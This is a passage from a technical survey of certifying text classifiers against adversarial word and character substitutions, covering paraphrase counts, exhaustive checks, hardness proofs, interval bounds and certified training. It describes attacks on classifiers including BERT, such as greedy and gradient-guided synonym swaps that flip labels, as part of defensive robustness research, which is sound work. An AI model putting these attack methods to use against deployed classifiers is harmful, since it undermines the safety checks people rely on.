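Pooling the annotators' whole sentences creates no new ones. Mixing phrases does, because one annotator's wording of a phrase can appear inside another's sentence if both reworded the same part of the original and had at least one wording in common. Mixing multiplied the median by 10 for Arabic and by about 33 for Chinese.

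The counts depended heavily on the help annotators received. For the Chinese sentences, the median network had 1.0 × 10⁵ versions when a native Chinese speaker built it, but 7.8 × 10⁹ when a native English speaker built it using four human translations. Since the sentences were the same, the figures partly measure how many wordings people can think of in a couple of hours.

Dreyer and Marcu also checked whether the versions in the network were grammatical. They had four human and five machine translations of every sentence, and for each translation they found the closest version in the network. They showed these 1,836 versions to three English speakers. 90% were judged grammatical by at least one speaker, and 96% were judged either grammatical or only slightly odd by at least one.

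Approval from one judge in three is a lenient standard, and versions that resemble real translations are probably better than average. But the count is so large that neither point matters much. If 99% of the versions in the median Arabic network were wrong, there would still be about two billion correct ones.

Even these networks left out many correct translations. When Dreyer and Marcu compared them with independent human translations, the closest version in the network differed by an average of 19% of its length for Arabic and 34% for Chinese. In a 24-word sentence, that is about five edits for Arabic and eight for Chinese. Roughly half of the edits involved small variations that the networks had omitted, such as an optional "the" or "of", the choice between "this" and "that", or a variant spelling.

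Extra annotators made the networks much larger but brought them little closer to other people's translations; a third changed the distances by no more than 1%. A set can therefore contain hundreds of billions of rewrites and still omit the one the next person writes. Dreyer and Marcu (2014) later released the networks as *HyTER Networks of Selected OpenMT08/09 Sentences*.

### About three options per word

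Going by the HyTER medians, a typical 24-word sentence has about as many versions as if each word had three interchangeable options. The 24th root of the lower median, 2.1 × 10¹¹, is 3.0, and the 24th root of the higher one, 8.5 × 10¹¹, is 3.1.

This estimate combines a median count with an average length, and it depends on how many annotators contributed. The single-annotator medians give a factor of only 1.8 or 1.9 per word. Small differences in the factor compound over long texts. For a 100-word text, a factor of 1.8 gives about 3 × 10²⁵ versions, while a factor of 3 gives about 5 × 10⁴⁷.

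A figure for one typical sentence length also cannot show that growth is exponential. A formula such as *n* to the power 8.2 gives the same result at 24 words but grows much more slowly for longer sentences. To tell the two apart, researchers would need reliable counts for sentences of many lengths.

Pang and colleagues grouped their networks by sentence length. The average number of versions rose from 775 for sentences of up to 10 words to 4,468 for those of 10 to 20 words and 29,202 for those of 20 to 30 words, then fell to 4,135 for those of 30 to 45 words. A few huge networks dominate these averages. The average logarithm of the count, which is less sensitive to them, was already falling after 20 words.

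Pang and colleagues attribute the lack of steady growth to their method. Translations of long sentences tend to differ in their overall structure, and the algorithm stops merging when structures differ. The decline is therefore weak evidence that long sentences have fewer paraphrases, but the data do not confirm exponential growth either. The argument for exponential growth depends mainly on the two premises about places and combinations.

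Bojar and colleagues asked six translators to write Czech versions of 50 news sentences, spending at most two hours on each. Translators who entered their options as short pieces of code produced an average of 255,000 versions per sentence, while those who used a web page averaged 49,000. When two translators worked on the same sentence, on average only 4.4% of their combined versions appeared in both sets.

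The overlap can be this small even when translators agree on most words. Suppose two translators each list five options at ten places in a sentence, and four of the five are the same at every place. Each translator then has 5¹⁰ versions, or about 9.8 million, and they share 4¹⁰, or about 1.0 million, which is under 6% of the combined set.

The language-learning company Duolingo keeps lists of accepted answers to its translation exercises. According to Duolingo's *Using AI to open up bottlenecks in course content creation*, "Unfortunately, someone put my wool sweater in the dryer" had more than six billion accepted Chinese translations. This was an extreme case, equivalent to about 12 options for each of the sentence's nine English words. In *Simultaneous Translation and Paraphrase for Language Education*, Mayhew, Bicknell and colleagues (2020) published lists for five other languages, excluding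 the 10% of sentences with the most translations and the 10% with the fewest. The remaining sentences averaged about 55 to 345 translations, depending on the language.

### Reordering, clause changes and optional words

Word substitutions account for only some of these versions. Each optional word doubles the count if its inclusion doesn't depend on the other choices, so ten such words multiply it by 1,024. One exercise published by Mayhew and colleagues asks for a Portuguese translation of "is my explanation clear?" The accepted answers may include or omit the article "a" and use either of two words for "explanation" and either of two verbs for "is". Those choices alone allow eight answers, and moving the verb to the front adds more.

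Restructuring a whole clause opens up new word choices. "At least 12 people died in last week's fighting" and "Last week's fighting took at least 12 lives" use different verbs, and each verb has its own alternatives. A sentence can use only one of these structures at a time, so its total number of rewrites is the sum of the counts for each structure. For a text with several sentences, the total is the product of the counts for each sentence.

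Lei and colleagues' attacks replaced whole sentences as well as individual words. Suppose a review has ten sentences, each sentence has five possible structures, and each structure allows 100 combinations of words. Each sentence then has 500 versions, and the review has 500¹⁰, or about 10²⁷.

If words could go in any order, the number of rewrites would grow faster than exponentially with sentence length. Twenty-four different words have 24! orders, or about 6 × 10²³, though nearly all of them are nonsense. Useful reordering mostly moves phrases, as when "he said" comes before, after or in the middle of a quotation. If a sentence has three phrases that can appear in any order, reordering multiplies the number of rewrites by six.

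If words can move only short distances, the growth is exponential again. When each word can move by at most one place, 24 words have 75,025 orders, another Fibonacci number. Dreyer and Marcu used a similar restriction when searching for the closest translation. Searching the combined networks took 0.285 seconds per sentence without reordering and about eight seconds when words could move within a window of five. Reordering did not consistently improve their scores, probably because the annotators had already included most of the useful orders.

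That search is fast because edit distance is a sum over the steps of a route, so the program does not have to examine each sentence separately. A neural classifier's score is generally not such a sum, so storing the rewrites compactly does not by itself make them easy to check.

### The substitution sets used in certification

The perturbation sets in certification research can be very large even though they leave out reordering, clause changes and optional words. Among the IMDB film reviews that Jia and colleagues used, the median review had 10³¹ possible versions and the maximum was 10²⁷¹. The product formula gives these counts exactly because every choice is independent.

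Each word has at most nine options, counting the original and up to eight alternatives. A set of 10³¹ versions, the median size, therefore needs at least 33 replaceable words, and a set of 10²⁷¹ needs at least 284. If each replaceable word had only one alternative, the median set would need about 103 replaceable words. The reviews can be hundreds of words long, so they reach these totals even though many words have few or no alternatives.

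The IMDB sets are much larger than the HyTER networks mainly because the reviews are longer. A 200-word review with 10³¹ versions has a growth factor of only 1.4 per word. If the HyTER factor of three applied instead, the same review would have about 10⁹⁵ versions. This is only an illustration, since nobody has built such networks for the reviews, but it suggests that even a set of 10³¹ rewrites may contain only a tiny share of the possible rewordings.

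Training on randomly reworded reviews can cover almost none of such a set. Jia and colleagues used at most 64 rewordings of each review, less than one part in 10²⁹ of a set of median size. A network trained on them can become more robust to the remaining versions only by generalising.

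## Why checking every rewrite is infeasible and exact proof is hard

At a million model runs a second, checking all 2.1 × 10¹¹ versions in the median Arabic HyTER network would take about 2.4 days. Checking the 10³¹ versions of the median IMDB review would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ years. A million computers, each running at that speed, would still need 3 × 10¹¹ years, more than twenty times the age of the universe.

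Enumeration therefore works only for small sets. A verifier with access to the model's weights may be able to check all the rewrites together, and for very simple models this takes almost no time. For neural networks, results from complexity theory (the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems) suggest that no exact method is fast in every case.

### What exhaustive checks cost and find

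Huang and colleagues ran exhaustive checks on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a dataset of sentences from film reviews, and AG News, a dataset of news articles. Each typo replaced a character with one from a neighbouring key, and each word change used a synonym from the Paraphrase Database. The table gives the number of model runs for the test text with the largest perturbation set.

| Dataset and type of change | Up to 1 change | Up to 2 | Up to 3 |
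|---|---|---|---|
| SST, words | 49 | 674 | 5,136 |
| SST, characters | 206 | 21,116 | 1,436,026 |
| AG News, characters | 722 | 260,282 | not run |

The character counts match the formula for limited substitutions with one alternative per position. A sentence with 205 replaceable characters has 1 + 205 + 20,910 = 21,116 versions with up to two typos, and allowing a third typo adds 1,414,910 more. Allowing a fourth would bring the total to about 73 million, and Huang and colleagues found the check infeasible for four or more typos. For AG News they stopped at two, because three would have required about 62 million runs for the largest text alone.

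HotFlip missed failures even in small sets of rewrites. The line "you've seen them a million times" has 26 letters, so it has only 26 versions with a single typo. The version with "sern" for "seen" changed a classifier's label from negative to positive, and HotFlip did not find it.

Huang and colleagues also compared four ways of training the same network. These are the accuracies on SST with up to three typos:

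| Training | Clean | Under attack | Under exhaustive check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| With random typos | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% |
| With the attack's own examples | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| For certification | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Training on the attack's examples raised accuracy under attack by 38 points but robust accuracy by only about 15. The resulting network was slightly more accurate under attack than the network trained for certification, but its robust accuracy was 47 points lower.

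In *Quantifying Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran similar checks on larger models and longer texts. They tested a BERT-based classifier on IMDB reviews, which average 215 words, and kept at most five synonyms per word. Their program tried the most sensitive words first and stopped as soon as a rewrite changed the label.

| Most words changed | Reviews certified | Average time per certified review |
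|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.3% | 3 seconds |
| 2 | 74.1% | 4 minutes |
| 3 | 61.5% | 1 hour 47 minutes |

They reported no results for four changes because the check took too long. Finding a failure was much quicker, at eight seconds on average with up to three changes, because the program could stop early.

These times also show that a million runs a second is a generous assumption. If every word in a 215-word review had five alternatives, there would be about 576,000 versions with up to two changes. Checking them in four minutes would take roughly 2,300 runs a second.

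For a text of *n* words with at most *v* options each, the number of versions with up to *r* changes grows no faster than (*nv*)^*r*. For any fixed *r*, this bound is a polynomial in *n*. Yang and colleagues therefore point out that certification against any fixed number of changes is tractable in the usual complexity-theory sense of taking polynomial time. In practice, checking every version soon becomes infeasible as *r* grows. With five alternatives per word, a 215-word review has about 4.6 × 10²³ versions with up to ten changes, and running the model on all of them at a million per second would take around 15 billion years.

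Many failures need more changes than an exhaustive check can cover. Checking every rewrite with up to three changes found a label-changing one for 38.5% of the IMDB reviews. An attack that could change up to a quarter of the words found one for 89.9% of a larger sample. This suggests that about half the reviews fail only after four or more changes.

### Large sets that are easy to check

A large perturbation set does not by itself make verification hard. Consider a linear bag-of-words classifier, which gives every word a fixed weight, adds up the weights and answers "positive" if the total is above zero. Suppose a review calls a film "great" and its plot "clever", and all its other words have zero weight. The permitted options have these invented weights:

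| Place | Options and weights |
|---|---|
| Film | great 2.0, good 1.4, decent 0.5 |
| Plot | clever 1.2, smart 1.0, neat 0.6 |

The lowest total comes from taking the lowest weight at each place, "decent" and "neat", which gives 1.1. This is above zero, so all nine versions are positive. In general, if *w*(*u*) is the weight of word *u* and *S*ᵢ is the list of options at place *i*,

minimum over *x′* in *B*(*x*) of Σ *w*(*x′*ᵢ) = Σ over *i* of [minimum over *u* in *S*ᵢ of *w*(*u*)].

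The verifier's work grows with the sum of the list lengths, while the number of rewrites grows with their product. A review with nine options at each of 284 places has about 10²⁷¹ versions, but the verifier looks up only 2,556 weights. A limit of *r* changes adds little work, because the verifier just finds the largest possible drop at each place and adds up the *r* largest.

The verifier can also handle some interaction between words. Suppose the score adds up a weight for each pair of neighbouring words, so that "not bad" can count as praise. The verifier can then work from left to right, storing the lowest score of any beginning that ends with each option at the current place. It uses these scores to calculate those for the next place. For the same 284 places, this uses about 23,000 pair weights.

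This shortcut works because each word interacts only with its neighbours. But a unit in a neural network can combine words from anywhere in the text and apply a nonlinear function to the result, so the most damaging word in one place may depend on choices made hundreds of words away.

One attack that Lei and colleagues tested used the network's gradient at the original text to treat the score as linear, which makes the best word swaps easy to choose. Against a convolutional network, which scans short windows of words, it changed the label for 9.1% of Yelp business reviews when it could replace up to 20% of the words. An attack that measured the real effect of each swap and made the best one each time succeeded for 45.0%, and one that tried combinations of up to five swaps succeeded for 55.9%. All three used the same word lists, so the difference came from how well each attack searched them.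 Lei and colleagues explain that a gradient describes only very small changes, while the vectors of two synonyms can be far apart.

### Models that answer queries but reveal nothing else

Sometimes a verifier can only submit texts and read the answers, for example when a company offers a classifier as an online service. Suppose the perturbation set has *N* rewrites and the verifier has tested all but one, getting the same label each time. A model that gives a different label only on the last rewrite would have given the same answers so far, so the verifier cannot tell it from a robust one. To certify a robust model with no chance of error, the verifier needs all *N* queries.

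Random testing may not help even when there are many failures, because a random search of *N* rewrites needs about *N*/*t* queries to find one of *t* failures. A set of 10³¹ rewrites could contain 10¹⁵ failures, and finding the first would still take about 10¹⁶ queries, or roughly 300 years at a million queries a second.

This argument uses only counting, so it doesn't depend on any unproved claim about algorithms. It does assume that the verifier has no information about the model except its answers. A verifier can do better if it has the weights or can prove that the model's answers change slowly from one rewrite to the next.

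### Finding, minimising, proving and counting

When the verifier does know the weights, the question is whether any algorithm can use them to avoid the search. Yang and colleagues distinguish four problems and give the complexity class of each for unrestricted tasks and networks.

| Problem | Question | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | Is there a rewrite that the model gets wrong? | in NP |
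| Minimising | What is the smallest number of changes that causes an error? | NP-hard |
| Proving | Does the model get every rewrite right? | in coNP |
| Counting | How many rewrites does the model get wrong? | #P-hard |

The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP contains those for which every "yes" has short evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. Deciding whether any rewrite makes the model fail is in NP, because the failing rewrite is the evidence and checking it takes one run of the model. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, and it is NP-complete if it is also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, though nobody has proved it. If they do differ, NP-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithms.

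Deciding whether a model withstands every rewrite is as hard as deciding whether some rewrite makes it fail, because answering one question answers the other. A failure is easier to confirm, since anyone can run the model on the altered text. Yang and colleagues note that a verifier might report no failures because it has a bug. A complete list of tested rewrites would confirm that there are none, but only if the set is small enough to list.

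Yang and colleagues gave up exactness for speed on the minimising problem. Their attack considers one place in the text at a time, tries every option there on a fixed number of promising partial rewrites, and keeps the most damaging results. It runs in polynomial time but may discard a partial rewrite that leads to the best solution. On IMDB, the successful attacks on BERT changed 2.9% of the words on average, compared with 8.5% for TextFooler. If an attack succeeds with four changes, no certificate can cover four changes, though fewer changes may also be enough to fool the model.

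Counting failures is at least as hard as determining whether any exist, since a count above zero means that at least one does. Yang and colleagues estimate the share of failures by random sampling instead of calculating it exactly.

### Why exact verification is NP-hard

Finding a failure is in NP, which only puts an upper limit on how hard it can be. To show that it is hard, researchers translate a known hard problem into a question about a classifier. Lei and colleagues start from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a target. For the list 4, 7, 9, 14 and the target 20, the answer is yes, because 4 + 7 + 9 = 20.

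In their translation, each number becomes a word whose vector has that number in its first position and zeros elsewhere. Each word has an alternative whose vector is all zeros, so keeping a word includes its number in the total and replacing it leaves the number out. The classifier adds up the vectors and calculates the squared distance between the total and the target. This distance can reach zero only if some of the numbers add up to the target. An algorithm that always found the rewrite with the smallest distance would therefore solve every subset-sum problem. (The formula in the published proof has a maximum where this argument needs a minimum.)

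This classifier is only slightly more complicated than the linear one. Both add up a contribution from each word, but this one squares the distance, so the best word at one position depends on the total from all the other positions.

The proof relies on large numbers. If a list has 100 whole numbers below 1,000, a program can go through them one by one and record every possible total, of which there are at most about 100,000. Such a record would be far too long for real word vectors, which have hundreds of coordinates, but the proof uses only one coordinate.

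A translation from another problem, 3-SAT, avoids large numbers. A 3-SAT formula consists of true-or-false variables and a list of clauses. Each clause lists three conditions, such as "A is true" or "B is false", at least one of which must hold. The problem is to decide whether any choice of values satisfies every clause.

Give each variable a word with one alternative, and let the original word stand for "false" and the alternative for "true". For each clause, add a hidden unit to the network that computes

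max(0, 1 − *a* − *b* − *c*),

where *a*, *b* and *c* are each 1 if the corresponding condition holds and 0 if it does not. The unit outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Let the classifier's margin be the sum of these outputs minus one half. The margin is negative only when every clause holds, so the set contains a misclassified text exactly when the formula has a solution. An algorithm that could decide robustness for every network with one hidden layer would therefore solve 3-SAT, which is NP-complete.

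These are worst-case results, and the proofs use networks that encode puzzles. A network trained on film reviews may be much easier to verify, especially if it was trained with verification in mind. For the SST network trained for certification, Huang and colleagues used a bounding method that needs only two model runs per sentence, and it verified a share of sentences comparable to the share verified by the exhaustive check. NP-hardness means that, unless P equals NP, no method can be exact and run in polynomial time for every network.

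### When greedy search comes with a guarantee

Some models fall between the linear case and the general one. Lei and colleagues looked for models on which a greedy attack, which repeatedly makes the most damaging remaining change, is provably close to the best possible attack. The property they use is submodularity, or diminishing returns. Let *g*(*S*) be the highest score for the wrong label that an attacker can reach by changing only words at the places in *S*. The function *g* is submodular if, whenever *S* is contained in *T* and *i* is a place outside *T*,

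*g*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *g*(*S*) ≥ *g*(*T* ∪ {*i*}) − *g*(*T*).

A further change then helps the attacker less when more words can already be changed. In that case, choosing *r* places greedily achieves at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the largest possible increase in the score.

This guarantee could also certify a text. Suppose the score for the wrong label must rise by 1.0 to change the answer, and greedy search with five changes raises it by 0.5. The best five changes can raise it by at most 0.5/0.63, or about 0.79, which is too little to change the answer.

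Lei and colleagues proved submodularity for two kinds of network under strict conditions. The first is a convolutional network whose windows do not overlap and whose final weights are never negative, and the proof covers only substitutions that do not lower any filter's output. The second is a recurrent network, which reads words in order. The proof requires it to have a single hidden unit, positive weights and an activation function that never decreases and flattens out as its input grows.

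The recurrent network is close to the easy linear case because a larger contribution from any word can never lower the final score. An attacker with no limit on changes can therefore choose the best option at each place separately. Lei and colleagues attacked more complex networks in their experiments, including one with 512 hidden units. Greedy attacks worked well on them, but the theorem doesn't show how close those attacks came to the worst case.

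### Transformers and texts of any length

Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, studied whether a given transformer that accepts or rejects texts accepts any text at all. A verifier can put a robustness claim in this form by asking whether the perturbation set contains any text that the model misclassifies. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, studied the same question for a simpler kind of transformer. The answers depend heavily on the permitted text length and arithmetic precision.

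| Source | Transformer | Text length | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sälzer and colleagues | precision can grow with the text | limit written in unary | NP-complete |
| Sälzer and colleagues | precision can grow with the text | limit written in binary | NEXPTIME-complete |
| Sälzer and colleagues | precision can grow with the text | any | undecidable |
| Sälzer and colleagues | fixed precision, repeating position codes | any | in NEXPTIME |
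| Sälzer and colleagues | fixed precision, any position codes | any | decidable, NEXPTIME-hard |
| Bergsträßer and colleagues | fixed precision, attention to one position at a time | any | EXPSPACE-complete |

NEXPTIME is like NP but allows exponential time to check the evidence, and EXPSPACE allows exponential memory. If a problem is undecidable, no program can answer every case correctly. The first two rows differ only in whether the question writes the length limit in unary or binary. Complexity theorists measure running time against the length of the question, and a limit of 1,000 words takes 1,000 tally marks in unary but only ten digits in binary. The same search therefore takes far more time relative to the length of the binary question.

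The undecidability proof uses tiling problems, where the task is to decide whether tiles can fill a grid under rules about which tiles may be neighbours. Successive rows of the grid can represent successive steps of a computer program, so no algorithm can solve every tiling problem. Sälzer and colleagues built a four-layer transformer that takes a list of tiles as its input text. The first two layers work out each tile's row and column, the third compares each tile with its neighbours, and the fourth combines the results. The transformer accepts a text only if it describes a valid tiling, so deciding whether it accepts any text requires solving the tiling problem.

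This construction uses hard attention, in which each position takes information only from the highest-scoring positions. Practical transformers use softmax attention, which gives every position some weight. Sälzer and colleagues left open whether their hardness results apply to softmax attention. According to Bergsträßer and colleagues, Sälzer and others proved in 2026 that verification is also undecidable for softmax transformers if their precision is finite but has no upper limit.

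Fixed precision on real hardware makes the problem decidable but still extremely hard. Bergsträßer and colleagues showed that a small transformer can check whether a text counts correctly in binary. With four-digit numbers, for example, the text must count from 0000 to 1111, with a marker after each number. At each marker, the transformer looks back to the previous marker and checks that the number has increased by one. A valid text must contain all 16 numbers, and each extra digit doubles the length.

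Bergsträßer and colleagues stacked many such counts into rows and compared each entry with the one above it. This made the shortest accepted text at least 2^(2^*N*) long, while the transformer's size grows only polynomially in *N*. Writing down even one accepted text can therefore take doubly exponential time. Deciding whether two transformers accept the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete.

The construction needs a transformer that can find the most recent matching position. If every layer attends backwards but selects the earliest match, the problem's complexity drops to nondeterministic exponential time (NEXPTIME in the table). Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for other restricted transformers that cannot encode such large counters and may be easier to verify.

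The NP-complete case is the closest match for the perturbation sets in certification research, because their texts have a known maximum length. Word substitution leaves the number of words unchanged, and *r* insertions add at most *r* words. The harder results apply to claims about texts of any length, such as the claim that a chatbot recognises every message containing a sincere question about whether it is human.

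### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

NP-hardness does not imply that a problem takes exponential time. Even if P and NP differ, an NP-hard problem could have an algorithm that takes about 2^√*n* steps. For *n* = 100, that is 1,024 steps, compared with about 10³⁰ for 2^*n*. Researchers who argue that exponential time is necessary often rely on a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999. It states that for some constant *c* > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with *n* variables needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps.

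The 3-SAT translation above turns each variable into one replaceable word. If the hypothesis is true, exact verification of a text classifier therefore needs exponential time in the number of replaceable words, even for networks with one hidden layer.

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each proved that the hypothesis is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm for *n* variables and *m* clauses as

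(*n* + *m*)^O(1) · 2^O(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*).

The exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(*cn*) for every constant *c* > 0. The algorithm works for clauses of any fixed length, so it also refutes the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the time needed approaches 2^*n* as clauses get longer. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents another algorithm. An internal Claude model found the core of this algorithm without human input. Both algorithms can also count the solutions, and both results have computer-checked proofs. A simpler refutation followed within a month, in Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

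None of this makes certification faster in practice. If we ignore the constant in the exponent and use base-2 logarithms, the exponent still equals *n* at 65,536 variables and falls to half of *n* only at about 10⁷⁷ variables. The actual algorithm needs even larger inputs before it helps. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it amounts to an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, while the longest IMDB reviews have about 2,000 words.

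In theory, the refutation does change what is known about verification. The networks in the 3-SAT translation, whose hidden units each depend on three words, now have a verification algorithm that takes less than exponential time. For networks whose units depend on the whole text, the refutation removes the support for the argument that exponential time is necessary. That conclusion may still be true because, as Fortnow points out in Computational Complexity, a false hypothesis can imply a true statement.

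The new algorithms do not automatically extend to these larger networks. To use them, a verifier would have to translate the network into short clauses, which generally requires extra variables to represent its internal calculations. If this adds too many variables, the saving disappears. Fortnow gives this as the reason the result does not help with subset sum, whose best algorithms still take about 2^(*n*/2) steps. Lei and colleagues based their proof on subset sum, so the classifiers in that proof are no easier to attack than before.

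The other hardness results do not depend on the hypothesis. The NP-hardness proofs translate one problem into another, and the proof of the query bound uses counting. The EXPSPACE result rules out a polynomial-time algorithm even if P equals NP, because some problems in EXPSPACE provably have none.

Nobody knows whether P equals NP. If it does, finding, minimising and proving can all be done in polynomial time for texts of limited length, provided the verifier knows the model's weights, though counting might remain hard. If it doesn't, every polynomial-time verifier must sometimes give a wrong answer or fail to reach one.

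## Bounding all word substitutions at once

Interval bound propagation can bound every combination of word substitutions in roughly the time of two model runs, though it fails to certify some texts whose predicted label no permitted substitution would change. The verifier computes a lower and an upper limit for the value of each unit in the network. These limits hold for every permitted rewrite, so the verifier can certify the text if the right label still scores highest in the worst case.

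### From word lists to a margin

The verifier starts with the word vectors. Suppose a word may be "good", "great" or "decent", and each vector has only two numbers: (1.0, 0.3), (1.2, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.4). The first number lies between 0.6 and 1.2 and the second between 0.1 and 0.4. These ranges form a rectangle or, with 300 numbers per word, a 300-dimensional box. If *φ*(*u*)ⱼ is the *j*th number in the vector of word *u*, and *S*ᵢ is the list of options at place *i*, the sides of the box are

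lowest = minimum over *u* in *S*ᵢ of *φ*(*u*)ⱼ, highest = maximum over *u* in *S*ᵢ of *φ*(*u*)ⱼ.

The box contains all three vectors, along with many points that match no word, such as (1.2, 0.4).

Each layer then needs a rule for converting input intervals into output intervals. A linear layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results, plus a constant. Its output is highest when inputs with positive weights are at their highest and those with negative weights at their lowest. If *a* is between 0.6 and 1.2 and *c* is between 0.1 and 0.4, then 2*a* − 3*c* + 1 is at most 2.4 − 0.3 + 1 = 3.1 and at least 1.2 − 1.2 + 1 = 1.0.

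The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. It never decreases as its input grows, so the verifier applies it to both endpoints, which turns the interval from −0.2 to 0.7 into 0 to 0.7. The same rule works for other functions that never decrease.

Some networks also multiply two numbers that both depend on the text. The smallest and largest possible products always occur at the ends of the two intervals, so the verifier multiplies each end of one interval by each end of the other and keeps the smallest and largest results. If one number is between −1 and 2 and the other is between 3 and 4, the four products are −3, −4, 6 and 8, so the bounds are −4 and 8.

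Attention layers, the core of a transformer, let each position in a text draw on the others. They use the softmax function to turn a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The weight of position *c* is highest when its own score is at its highest value *h*_c and every other score is at its lowest value *ℓ*ⱼ:

highest weight = exp(*h*_c) / [exp(*h*_c) + Σ over *j* ≠ *c* of exp(*ℓ*ⱼ)].

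Swapping the highest and lowest values gives the lowest weight. Jia and colleagues worked out the product and softmax rules to bound text networks that use these operations.

At the last layer, the verifier certifies the text if the correct label's lowest score is higher than the highest score of every other label.

The verifier reads each alternative's vector once to build the boxes, then computes a lower and an upper bound for each value that an ordinary run of the network would compute. Because it never processes a complete rewrite, its work grows with the sum of the list lengths rather than their product, as with the linear classifier.

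### A safe score that intervals cannot certify

Intervals are cheap because they discard the connections between units, and this can make them miss a robust score. Suppose a text has two replaceable words, each represented by one number. The number *x*₁ can be 1.0, 0.6 or 1.2, and *x*₂ can be 0.8 or 0.5. The network computes

score = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁ + 1),

and gives the right label whenever the score is above 0.5. There are only six versions of the text:

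| *x*₁ | *x*₂ | First term | Second term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 |

The true score is between 1.0 and 1.2, well above the threshold, so the network is robust. The interval verifier starts with *x*₁ between 0.6 and 1.2 and *x*₂ between 0.5 and 0.8. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ is then between −0.2 and 0.7, so the first term is between 0 and 0.7. The second term is between 0.3 and 1.2, so the sum is between 0.3 and 1.9. Since 0.3 is below the threshold, the verifier cannot certify the text.

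A value of 0.3 would require *x*₁ − *x*₂ to be zero or less in the first term and 0.7 in the second. Both terms use the same *x*₁ and *x*₂, so this cannot happen. When the difference is between 0 and 1, any increase in one term cancels an equal decrease in the other. The interval rules bound each term separately, so they do not account for this cancellation.

The boxes around the words do not cause this problem, because the score would still lie between 1.0 and 1.2 even if *x*₁ and *x*₂ could take any value in their intervals.

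### Allowing only a few changes

The boxes let every word change at once, so the bounds are looser than necessary when a claim covers only a few changes. Suppose two positions each hold a 0, a substitution can change either to a 1, and only one of them may change. The possible inputs are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), but the box around them also contains (1, 1). A unit that adds the two numbers would get the interval 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1.

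Huang and colleagues replaced the box with a simplex, a shape that generalises the triangle. Its corners are the original text and every text made from it by a single substitution. In this example, the simplex is a triangle whose corners are the three possible inputs.

To allow up to *r* changes, they move every other corner *r* times as far from the original. If *x*₀ stands for the original text's vectors and *p*ₘ for those of the text with substitution *m*, the new corner is

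*v*ₘ = *x*₀ + *r*(*p*ₘ − *x*₀).

The enlarged simplex contains every text with *r* changes because such a text is exactly the average of *r* corners:

*x*₀ + Σ (*p*ₘ − *x*₀) = (1/*r*) Σ *v*ₘ,

where both sums run over the *r* substitutions made. For fewer changes, the average includes some copies of *x*₀.

With two changes allowed, the triangle in the example has corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The text with both changes, (1, 1), is halfway between the last two corners. But the triangle now also contains (2, 0), which no text produces, so the bounds get looser as *r* grows.

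The verifier runs each corner through the first layer, records the lowest and highest value of every unit, and uses ordinary intervals for the later layers. The number of corners does not depend on *r*. The SST sentence with over 1.4 million versions has only 206.

The first layer can still take a lot of computation if any character may replace any other. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) point out in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* that this may require tens of thousands of passes through that layer.

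### Training a network to be certifiable

Intervals are nearly useless for most networks that nobody has trained with certification in mind. Among the IMDB reviews, Jia and colleagues could certify 0.1% for an ordinary convolutional network. The solution was to include the bounds in the training objective. Training normally reduces a loss, which measures how badly the network's scores fit the correct labels. Certified training reduces a mixture of two losses:

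(1 − *κ*) × ordinary loss + *κ* × worst-case loss.

The worst-case loss uses the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible scores for the others. The interval rules are ordinary arithmetic, so standard training software can adjust the weights to improve these bounds. On IMDB, Jia and colleagues raised *κ* gradually from 0 to 0.8.

Training started with tiny boxes around the original words and slowly expanded them. Starting with full-sized boxes lowered certified accuracy by about 5 percentage points for the convolutional network and 22 for a network that averages the word vectors.

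The shape of the boxes also mattered, because a group of synonyms may lie along a diagonal in the original vector space, leaving the smallest box around them mostly empty. Jia and colleagues added a trainable layer that transforms each word's vector before the verifier draws the box. Without this layer, or with the box drawn before the transformation, the convolutional network reached at most 52.2% certified accuracy on their development reviews.

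Words outside the substitution vocabulary have no alternatives, so a network could be certified as robust by relying on those words alone. To prevent this, Jia and colleagues deleted them from every review.

The table shows results for three networks on 1,000 IMDB reviews. The LSTM is a recurrent network that updates a memory state after each word. "Augmented" training added four random rewordings of each review.

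| Network | Training | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | ordinary | 9.6% | 0.8% |
| Averaged word vectors | augmented | 34.6% | 3.5% |
| Averaged word vectors | certified | 70.5% | 68.9% |
| Convolutional | ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Convolutional | augmented | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Convolutional | certified | 75.0% | 74.2% |
| LSTM | ordinary | 6.9% | 0.0% |
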